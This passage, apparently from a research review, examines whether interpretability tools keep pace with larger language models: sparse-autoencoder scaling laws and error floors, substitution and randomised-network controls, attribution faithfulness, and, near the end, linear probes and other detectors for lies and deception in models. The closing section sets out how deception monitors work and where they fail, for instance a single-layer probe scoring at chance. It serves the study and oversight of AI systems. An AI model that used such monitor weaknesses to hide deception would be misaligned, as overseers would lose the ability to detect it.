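Gao and colleagues report an exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. At that rate, halving the reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents, compared with 71 times as many for GPT-4 at $k = 32$. This comparison gives a rough idea of the effect of model size, because the two models also differ in design and the dictionaries were at slightly different depths.

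The finding has three limits. It comes from a single family of models, which outsiders cannot inspect. Gao and colleagues studied only one depth, five sixths of the way through each model. They also kept $k$ fixed, which may exaggerate the decline. If a larger model uses more concepts at once, 32 latents per token can represent a smaller share of them. Since the exponent for GPT-4 improves as $k$ rises, a study that increased $k$ with model size might have found a smaller decline, or none.

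Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) report a second, much smaller comparison in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained dictionaries of 32 thousand latents on three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family, at comparable layers near the middle. The error was 0.204 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.257 for the one with 8 billion, which agrees with the GPT-4 series. However, they trained each dictionary only once and did not enlarge it for the larger models. The error also varies by layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.287 to 0.319 across three layers at the same width, a spread of 0.032, compared with the difference of 0.053 between the two Qwen3 models.

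### What the floor might be

In principle, reconstruction error should have no floor, since a wide enough dictionary could give every activation its own latent. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, but they added the second term because the formula fitted substantially worse without it.

Their tentative explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be close to random noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained dictionaries on random data with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, and found an exponent of only 0.04. At that rate, halving the error takes about 34 million ($2^{25}$) times as many latents. The error from a noise-like component would therefore keep shrinking as the dictionary grew, but so slowly that it would appear as a constant in a fitted curve.

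Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the error itself. "Dark matter" is their name for the variation in activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and concentrated on layer 20 of the model with 9 billion parameters. For dictionaries of between 16 thousand and 1 million latents, with about 60 active at once, they fitted

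$$\text{error} = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

At 1 million latents this gives an error of about 0.219, of which 85% is floor.

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error vector from the original activation with a linear map. If the dictionary were only missing some concepts that the model stores as directions, much of the error should be predictable in this way. Depending on the dictionary, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. The part that no linear map could predict, which they call nonlinear error, stayed at about 0.122 of the total variation in the activations as the dictionary grew. At 1 million latents, the fits divide the total of 0.219 roughly as follows:

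- 0.033 comes from concepts that a wider dictionary would learn.
- 0.064 is linearly predictable but would remain at any width.
- 0.122 is nonlinear error.

The division assumes that the trends continue beyond the widths they tested.

The nonlinear error does seem to differ in kind from missing concepts. Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the two kinds of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are modest. The nonlinear error also contributes to the drop in performance when researchers run the model on the reconstruction, and its share of that drop is roughly proportional to its size.

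One experiment suggests that the floor depends partly on the encoder. Engels and colleagues replaced the ordinary encoder, which chooses its latents in a single step, with a slower search for a better combination of latents, and kept the same dictionary. The total error fell by 3 to 5%, and the fitted floor fell from 0.186 to 0.136. More than a quarter of the apparent floor therefore came from how the encoder used the dictionary, and a wider dictionary with the same encoder would not have removed that part. The nonlinear error fell only from 0.122 to 0.117, so it is the better candidate for a lasting limit. However, it stayed constant as the dictionary grew only at the middle layers of the two Gemma models. At the other layers they checked, it fell somewhat, though they had fewer dictionaries there to judge by.

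### Concepts that are not single directions

A dictionary entry is a straight line through the space of activations, but some concepts may have a different shape. Engels and others had already found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models when Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) wrote *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, which studies how dictionaries behave when activations contain such shapes, or "feature manifolds".

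They begin with the simple case, in which every concept is a single direction, either present or absent. The best use of each new latent is then to learn the most common concept the dictionary still lacks. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$, a dictionary with $n$ latents has an error that falls as $n^{-a}$, and the number of concepts it finds grows in proportion to $n$. Diminishing returns in error are harmless here, since each new latent lowers the error by less only because it learns a rarer concept.

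Manifolds can upset this. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but the autoencoders kept lowering their training loss by spreading dozens of latents around it, each covering a short arc. In a real dictionary, latents used in this way are not available for rarer concepts. Suppose that the loss on a manifold falls as $m^{-b}$ when $m$ latents cover it. If $b$ is greater than $a$, the dictionary still finds new concepts in proportion to its width. If $b$ is smaller than $a$, the number of concepts it finds grows only as

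$$n^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, for example, ten times more latents would find only five times more concepts. In one simulation with a single manifold among many ordinary concepts, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. This would not show up in the reconstruction error, which would keep falling smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way, but their evidence suggests they may not. Every point on their circle was the same distance from the centre, whereas in a real model the distance varies because a concept can be present weakly or strongly. When they allowed for this, the autoencoders used only about two latents per dimension of the manifold. They also reasoned that if many latents represented one manifold, neighbouring latents would point in almost the same direction, but they found few such neighbours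 in a set of Gemma Scope dictionaries. Wasted latents could explain poor returns from width, but there is little evidence so far that they do.

### Curvature and the Gemma models

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation and tests it on far more dictionaries: all 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 68 layers in total. For each layer, the study estimates how quickly the error falls as dictionaries get wider and measures the shape that the activations form. The two most important measurements of shape are intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways activations vary within a small neighbourhood, and curvature, which is how much the shape bends away from a flat surface as the neighbourhood gets larger.

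Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in the width exponent between layers of the smaller model and 93% in the larger one, with more curved layers having worse exponents. Curvature also tends to change with depth, so Zaher and colleagues tested whether a layer's position would predict its exponent just as well. They held out blocks of neighbouring layers, fitted the relationship on the rest and predicted the exponents of the held-out layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the variation in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. The best formula based on depth alone explained 18% in the larger model, and in the smaller one every such formula was less accurate than using the average exponent.

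In real models, curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together. To separate their effects, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial shapes in which the two varied independently, then trained TopK autoencoders on each. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary got wider, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the widest dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the 13 flat shapes almost perfectly.

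A few dictionary entries can combine only into a flat patch, which fits a curved surface badly, like a flat tile on a globe. Zaher and colleagues argue that when $k$ is small, part of the gap would remain however many entries the dictionary had, though in their conclusion they leave open whether it persists at infinite width. That argument is hard to reconcile with the point that a dictionary with an entry in every direction could reconstruct anything, since one would expect the gap to close as the tiles get smaller.

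Zaher and colleagues also have thin evidence on floors in real models. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, which are too few to estimate where a curve levels off. They could fit floors at six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the layers with more curvature and higher intrinsic dimension had higher floors. But with three layers per model, the order would match in both models by chance about one time in 36.

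The two Gemma models also allow a limited test of model size. Zaher and colleagues fitted the relationship between curvature and exponent on one model and used it to predict the exponents in the other. The relationship fitted on the 2B model explained 92% of the variation between layers in the 9B model, compared with 93% for the best possible fit of the same form. Predicting from 9B to 2B worked equally well. A layer in the larger model therefore had about the exponent expected for a layer of the same shape in the smaller model, with no separate effect of size. If large models are harder to reconstruct, the reason may be that their activations form more complicated shapes. Two models from one family, less than five times apart in size, are too few to establish whether shapes get more complicated as models grow.

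Comparing model sizes at a single depth is risky because the exponent also varies between layers of the same model. When Zaher and colleagues fitted it without a floor, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 across three layers of the 2B model. A difference that large could easily hide a difference between models or be mistaken for one.

### Training data

A curve can also level off because the widest dictionaries have not finished training. Google trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to 16 thousand latents on 4 billion tokens, and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a dictionary needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Zaher and colleagues estimate from that rule that the widest dictionaries needed about 60 billion tokens. When they fitted the floors, they had to discard some points that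 did not fit any curve of the expected kind, including cases where a wider dictionary had a higher error than a narrower one. Most of the discarded points were at the two largest widths. Engels and colleagues fitted their curve to dictionaries from the same collection, so undertraining may account for some of the floor they found. Undertraining cannot explain the results on artificial shapes, because every width there trained under the same stopping rule.

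To measure how much data a dictionary needs, Koriagin and colleagues separated two quantities that people usually lump together: the total number of activations the autoencoder sees during training and the number of unique ones. An autoencoder can see a stored set of activations many times, but it can't learn a concept that never appears in the set. In 96 training runs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with $k = 32$, they fixed the total and varied the number of unique activations. Accuracy rose quickly with more unique activations and then levelled off, after which repeating old activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones.

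Wider dictionaries needed more unique activations before their error levelled off. With the largest training budget, a dictionary of 16 thousand latents needed between 20 and 40 million and one of 128 thousand needed between 160 and 320 million, so the requirement roughly doubled each time the width doubled. Their errors were 0.347 and 0.280 respectively. If the pattern held up to 16 million latents, a dictionary that wide would need about 20 to 40 billion unique activations, which is in line with the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for theirs. Researchers who widen a dictionary without adding data may see a plateau that more data would have removed.

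However, the curve that Koriagin and colleagues fitted still levels off at an error of 0.240, even with unlimited width and data. They extrapolated this limit from dictionaries spanning only an eightfold range of widths.

### Whether the floor rises with model size

Three of the studies allow a rough check for the rising floor that would support the pessimists. Each provides a fitted floor and an exponent for a particular model:

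| Fit | Subject model | Position | Active latents | Exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koriagin and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | layer 15 | 32 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | layer 20 | about 60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | five sixths through | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 is by far the largest of the three models, but it doesn't have the highest floor. With 60 active latents, to match the Gemma dictionaries, the GPT-4 law gives a floor of 0.189, almost the same as Gemma's 0.186. The exponents look worse for GPT-4. Taken at face value, the table suggests that each further reduction in error is harder to achieve in larger models, but that the floor is no higher.

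The comparison is weak evidence because the studies used different layers, kinds of autoencoder and ranges of width, and because a curve-fitting procedure can often trade a higher floor for a better exponent. When Zaher and colleagues fitted curves without a floor to the Gemma models, the exponents at GPT-4's relative depth were within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 figure, so the small models looked no easier to reconstruct. With a floor in the formula, the exponents for three layers of the 2B model rose to between 0.38 and 0.40, which makes that model look much easier to reconstruct. A proper test, which none of these studies runs, would fit floors across several sizes of one model family, at matched layers and with dictionaries trained to convergence.

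### Whether wider dictionaries have better latents

Optimists can reply that wider dictionaries improve in ways that matter more than reconstruction error, which was never the goal. Gao and colleagues measured the quality of the latents directly, mostly on GPT-2 small. In one test, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment or language. In another, they built a simple pattern of words to describe when each latent was active, then checked how well it matched. In a third, they removed one latent at a time and counted how many of the model's possible next words were affected, reasoning that a real concept should affect only a few. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of them, compared with 60% for removing a single dimension of the residual stream.

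All three measures generally improved as the dictionary got wider. Even where reconstruction error has almost stopped falling, a wider dictionary may still give researchers more usable latents. This supports the optimists about larger dictionaries, but it does not show how latent quality changes as the subject model grows.

Raising the number of active latents, $k$, is the easiest way to lower the error, but it had a more mixed effect on the latents. They became better at the classification tasks and narrower in their effects, but harder to describe with simple patterns. Koriagin and colleagues also found that lower error does not always come with better latents. As they added unique activations, two of their three dictionaries got worse on a measure of absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to respond to some cases because a more specific latent responds instead.

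Automated scores can also make a wide dictionary look better than it is. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responds to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well under an earlier method, although it also covers many cases in which the latent is inactive. They found that this kind of mistake gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

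When the researchers looked at random activations of the GPT-4 latents, and not just the strongest ones, they found that many latents still responded to more than one thing. They thought that better techniques, more latents and more training data might fix this. GPT-4 also predicts text much less well when its activations are replaced with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, so the roughly 30% of the variation that the reconstruction misses includes information the model uses.

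## Whether explanations match what the model computes

An SAE can copy a model's activations closely and still lose information the model needs. Researchers check whether an explanation is faithful in two main ways. In a substitution test, they replace part of the model with the explanation of that part, run the model and measure how much worse it performs. In a null-model test, they apply the interpretability method to an untrained network and see whether the results look just as convincing.

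### The cost of substitution

Gao and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure that earlier researchers had used.

Both figures describe the same rise in prediction loss. The 98.2% is the share of the loss recovered compared with setting the activations to zero, a comparison that flatters almost any reconstruction. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page in an online catalogue of dictionaries, gives an example. Gemma 2 2B has a loss of 2.94 when intact, 3.05 with the reconstruction in place and 12.44 with the activations at zero, so the dictionary's score is

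$$\frac{12.44 - 3.05}{12.44 - 2.94} \approx 0.99$$

But this dictionary leaves a quarter of the variation in the activations unexplained. Setting those activations to zero makes the model predict about as badly as guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.45.

The score looks much worse when measured in compute, because language models improve slowly as developers add compute. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and zeroing the activations adds 10. A score of 98.2% then means the loss still rises by 0.18, or 9%. A tenfold increase in compute typically lowers the loss by about a tenth, so a 9% rise would undo most of the benefit of that increase.

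The 10% figure comes from one dictionary on one model, so it shows poor performance but not how performance changes with model size. Figures from a series of models would also need careful interpretation, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as models improve. The same 0.18 rise in loss would be equivalent to losing a larger share of a larger model's compute, so a score in units of compute could get worse with model size even if the damage to predictions stayed the same.

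When Gao and colleagues widened their dictionaries at a fixed sparsity, the damage fell smoothly along with the reconstruction error. But at the same error, TopK autoencoders did less damage than other kinds. The damage also depends on which part of the model is reconstructed. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the loss more than doing the same to the output of a single attention or MLP layer, although the reconstruction errors were similar. They suggest that one layer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in what later layers receive.

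### SAE errors and random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. He measured the distance between an activation in GPT-2 small and the SAE's reconstruction of it, then moved the original activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random move. This suggested that SAEs were systematically losing information the model used, and that lowering the reconstruction error might not fix the problem.

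Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A direction chosen at random ignores this pattern, which may be why the model is less sensitive to changes along it. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated artificial activations that vary in the same way as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the random direction. SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful against this baseline. At layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the new random errors, though the comparison varied considerably between layers.

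A related experiment also found that reconstructions behave fairly similarly to real activations. For *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), researchers gradually moved one activation towards another and noted where the model's output changed abruptly. When they moved it towards the other activation's reconstruction instead, the change came only slightly later, which they attribute to lost information.

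These replies explain Gurnee's result but are only partly reassuring. If an SAE's errors do about as much damage as realistic random errors, the SAE is not preferentially preserving the information that matters most to the model's output. The errors are also uneven across texts. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly do poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so an auditor who switches to a larger dictionary may still miss the same things. Gurnee's result and both replies concern only GPT-2, so they are evidence about how serious the errors are in that model, not about how they change with model size.

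One possible remedy is to train the SAE on the substitution test itself, so that it learns to preserve the model's output rather than its activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these end-to-end SAEs generally have larger reconstruction errors than ordinary SAEs but change the model's predictions less. However, the latents of end-to-end SAEs did not affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs. An end-to-end SAE might also pass the test without being faithful, if it preserves the output by sending information through the later layers along a different route from the one the model normally uses.

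Researchers who only want to test a latent's effect can avoid most of the damage. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that keeps the reconstruction error in place. If $z$ is the original list of latent strengths and $z'$ is the edited list, the new activation is

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

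The model then receives its original activation plus the intended change, so any effect comes from the edit and not from a faulty reconstruction. But the method does not explain the reconstruction error, and the edited activation may be unlike any the model normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe an edit that changed the answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit, so the result did not show how the model normally reached its answer.

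### An apparent decline with model size

The February 2026 blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compares TopK autoencoders trained on a middle layer of three small models from the open Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. With 8 active latents, the share of variance explained rose with model size, from 81% to 91% to 96%. But substituting the reconstruction for the original activations also increased the loss more in larger models, by 63%, 67% and 73%.

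The two results can both be true because activations varied far more in the largest model. At the middle layer, their total variation was about 18 times that in the smallest model, and nearly all of it lay along a single direction. The absolute error was almost four times as large, but it was a smaller share of the total. An SAE can explain most of this variation by reconstructing that one direction accurately, while missing smaller variations that the model needs to predict text. Any comparison of reconstruction error between models can mislead in the same way, because that measure also divides by the total variation.

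The author warns that the result is "not evidence for a hard interpretability ceiling". The confidence intervals for the three models overlapped, and each SAE came from a single training run. The pattern also weakened when more latents were active. Most importantly, every SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens, even though the larger models' SAEs had wider dictionaries, which need more data. With 8 latents active at a time, only 12% of the latents for the 410-million-parameter model ever activated on the test text.

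The author later retrained two of the SAEs with 32 active latents on ten times as much data. Before retraining, substitution raised the loss by 27% in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. Afterwards, it raised the loss by 10% and 8%. The author did not repeat this comparison with 8 active latents, where the decline had been clearest. At that setting, more training cut the increase in loss from 66% to 33% in the smallest model, but the largest model has no matching result. The post therefore shows a decline when the SAEs were trained on less data, which reversed in the only case where the SAEs for both models were retrained on more.

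The author also estimated that the SAE needed about 71 active latents in the smallest model and 98 in the largest to keep the rise in loss to 15% at the middle layer. That is 38% more for a model almost six times the size, and some of the difference may again be due to undertraining. The estimate supports the suspicion that holding sparsity fixed makes large models look harder to explain than they are.

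The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs that Google has released for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers could now run a much better version of the substitution test by repeating it across this hundredfold range of sizes within one model family.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Null-model tests became well known in 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. Such maps can hardly depend on what the network has learned.

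*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that probes, SAEs and circuit analysis have the same weakness. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. It had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

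Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result in a language model by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. The usual statistical correction would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's accuracy is harder to correct for, because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn that certain words are common in bad reviews.

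Beating chance is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned something. A probe on the trained model should also beat the same probe on a randomised copy. When Méloux and colleagues applied this test, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They trace many of the field's problems to the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model equally well.

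*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) applied the randomised control to SAEs. It used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with copies whose weights were random numbers with the same average and spread as the originals. As a stricter control, it gave a trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

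They then scored the latents automatically. A language model wrote a description of what activated each latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the latent. A good description should make these judgements accurate. In the largest model, scores for latents from the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

Heap and colleagues suggest that this happens because text is already sparse. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and a random network largely preserves that pattern. The SAE may then be describing the input quite accurately, so a high score doesn't show that the latent represents something the model learned.

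This failure does change with model size. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Scores for trained models rose too, but they became worse at separating learned structure from structure already in the text. The dictionaries also got wider as the subject models grew, and Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in a wider dictionary are more specific and so easier to describe. This is a reason to trust high scores less in large models, but it does not show that SAEs find less there.

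Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models with another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In randomised models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. The SAEs had apparently captured something produced by training that the usual score did not detect. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

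Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers can build such controls by randomising one block of a network, rotating its activations or shuffling the labels, which often takes no more compute than a single run. Twenty random versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. Checking SAEs by full randomisation takes more compute, because each randomised network needs its own dictionary. Méloux and colleagues also answer the pragmatists, who would judge a tool by whether it is useful, by arguing that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false discoveries too if it has no control.

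### Randomised dictionaries

Another control is to leave the subject model alone and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version they fixed the dictionary entries at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder. In a third they let the dictionary entries learn but kept each one close to its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on four standard measures:

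| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Restricted entries were not always random. In the third version, an entry could turn up to about 37 degrees from where it began, which left room to learn: it could gain a component of 0.6, out of a maximum of 1, along some useful new direction. Even so, if good scores depended on finding the right concepts, the restrictions should have lowered the scores more than they did.

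Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, about 20 of them active at a time, so they could check directly which concepts an SAE had found. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation, about what the scaling law predicts for the largest GPT-4 dictionary. But three of the types recovered only 7 to 9% of the concepts, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the common concepts. If larger models contain more rare concepts, this bias would do more harm as models grow, but the experiment did not test that.

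Short training may explain some of the poor results. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, whereas Google used 4 billion for dictionaries less than a quarter as wide as the ones Korznikov's team trained for Gemma. Two papers from 2026 suggest that this difference could matter. Both test whether SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same dictionary, as they should if they are finding real concepts. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, dictionaries could be barely more alike than random ones even when reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that longer training on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model raised the similarity to more than four times the random level.

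The results on Gemma and Llama weaken the case for wider dictionaries, which rests partly on scores like these. An improvement in such a score is better evidence when a randomised SAE does not show it too. The results do not show a trend, since the two models come from different families.

### Attribution in larger models

Researchers usually test attribution by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for such a test. The scores must predict the effects of changes to the input, and those changes must be of a kind that appeared in training. Gradient-based methods fail the first condition because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while the user wants to know the effect of removing a whole word. Methods that remove words fail the second because text with gaps is unlike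 the model's training text.

Few studies have tested attribution across sizes of language model. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest early attempt. LIME scores words by removing some of them and fitting a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Heyen and colleagues applied it to four versions of DeBERTaV3, with 22 to 304 million parameters, on 100 examples from each of three datasets. Removing the top-scoring words lowered the model's confidence most in the largest version. On one commonsense dataset, the faithfulness score rose from 0.30 to 0.39. Agreement between LIME's scores and the words people had highlighted stayed about the same.

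This trend is the opposite of the one pessimists expect, but Heyen and colleagues doubted the measure behind it. In some tasks, removing the important words leaves the right answer unchanged, so a faithful explanation can score badly. The measure also has no random baseline, and when a model starts out more confident, its confidence can drop further whichever words are removed. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reviews the few other comparisons. One found no consistent effect of size in models of up to 355 million parameters, and the results depended on the dataset and the attribution method. Another found that the measure Heyen and colleagues used disagreed with other measures of faithfulness.

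In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) added the missing baseline, random selections of words. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each explanation, they kept the highest-scoring fifth of the words and checked whether these preserved the prediction better than each of 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation is better than random if its words do better than more than half of the random selections. They tried both deleting the remaining words and replacing them with words from other examples.

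When Basu and Chakraborty deleted words, the attributions did worse than random selections in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Gradients often gave the highest scores to minor words at the start of a sentence. The results also depended on whether words were deleted or replaced. For a Llama 3.2 model on a reasoning task, attributions based on attention won 86% of comparisons under one of these tests and 43% under the other. They claim no trend with size, and their figures show no obvious one. When words were deleted, attributions based on attention won about 60% of comparisons on average across the four datasets for both GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is a weak test because the models come from different families, but it suggests that poor performance at every size is more likely than a steady decline.

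Other recent work leaves the question of size open. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but does so to show that one attribution method beats others. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for SAE latents with the measured effects of changing those latents. Different attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another but poorly with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is little evidence that any of them is right. The methods also detected sentiment that researchers had added to a text much better (AUROC 0.79) than sentiment they had removed (0.52, close to guessing).

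Depth may cause trouble for a shortcut that assigns credit to internal components. The slow method, activation patching, swaps in activations from a different prompt, with a separate run for every component. The shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of all components at once from a gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{other}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

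Here $a$ is the component's activation and $M$ is a measure of the output. The estimate is accurate if the output changes in proportion to the activation, which is less likely in a deep network with many nonlinear steps.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution patching, a fast approximation, with activation patching, the slower method it approximates. The comparison used sentences such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Tom". For MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.006, so attribution patching gave almost no information about the layers' real effects on the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues regard attribution patching as less reliable in deep networks generally, but this figure comes from one model and one task, so it shows how inaccurate the method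 was in that case and not whether it gets worse as models grow.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then replaced the gradient with a quantity that treats some of the nonlinear steps as constants. The new method needs no more runs than the old one, and its correlation with the slow method for the same MLP layers was 0.96. It helped less with attention layers. It also generally matched the slow method well in other models with up to 7 billion parameters. The failure in GPT-2 Large therefore came from a bad approximation, and a better one almost entirely corrected it.

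## What probes read from larger models, and whether dictionaries improve on them

Probes have a more modest aim than dictionaries or attribution. A probe only has to predict one property, such as whether a statement is a lie, without explaining how the model reaches its output. Researchers can score that prediction the same way on a model of any size, which makes probes the easiest post-hoc method to compare across models. However, a high score may reveal little about how a model works.

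### How a linear probe works

For a lie detector, researchers usually record activations at a single layer, often at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. Logistic regression then fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ to the labelled examples:

$$P(\text{lie} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probe assigns high probabilities to lies and low ones to honest answers. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples. A simpler method skips the regression and computes $w$ like a steering vector, by subtracting the average activation for honest answers from the average for lies.

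In both cases, the score for a new text depends on how far its activations lie along $w$. Researchers should choose settings, such as the layer, on one set of examples and measure AUROC on another.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information, as the probe on a randomised BERT illustrated. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that a direction can detect a concept well but have little effect on what the model writes. It tested how well various methods detected 500 concepts in the activations of Gemma 2 models, and whether adding each method's direction to the activations made the model write about the concept, which is called steering. Linear probes detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.94 but scored only 0.10 out of 2 for steering. Directions from the subtraction recipe detected concepts equally well and scored 0.24 for steering.

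Two directions can therefore be equally accurate but affect the model differently, and accuracy alone doesn't show which one the model uses. Poor steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the information either, because logistic regression fits the direction that best separates the examples, and that direction can include components that only cancel out noise.

Probe accuracy also depends on what the model knows. If a small model can't tell that a statement is false, no probe will find that knowledge in its activations. AUROC may rise with model size only because larger models represent the property more clearly. The increase doesn't show that the probe recovers a larger share of everything the model represents, so probes can improve while more of the model remains unexplained.

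### Accuracy as models grow

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026), in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, tested deception probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% with each tenfold increase in size, or roughly 13% over the whole range. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.81, so size accounted for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy between models.

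The best layer for a probe varied between models and between kinds of deception. On one test, a single-layer probe scored about 0.51, almost exactly chance, while a combination of probes from several layers scored 0.91. Someone who tried only that single layer might have concluded that the model did not represent this kind of deception in a form probes could detect.

Reporting only the best layer's score can favor larger models, because they have more layers and so more chances to score well by luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which reports a probe signal that grows with scale, controlled for this by probing 12 layers in every model and choosing between them on separate data. Choosing on the test data would have raised the average accuracy on each task by only 0.001 to 0.019, and the increase was not generally larger in deeper models.

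The widest range of sizes comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They compared four detectors:

- a language model that reads the subject model's written reasoning
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the subject model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions
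- a linear probe designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation
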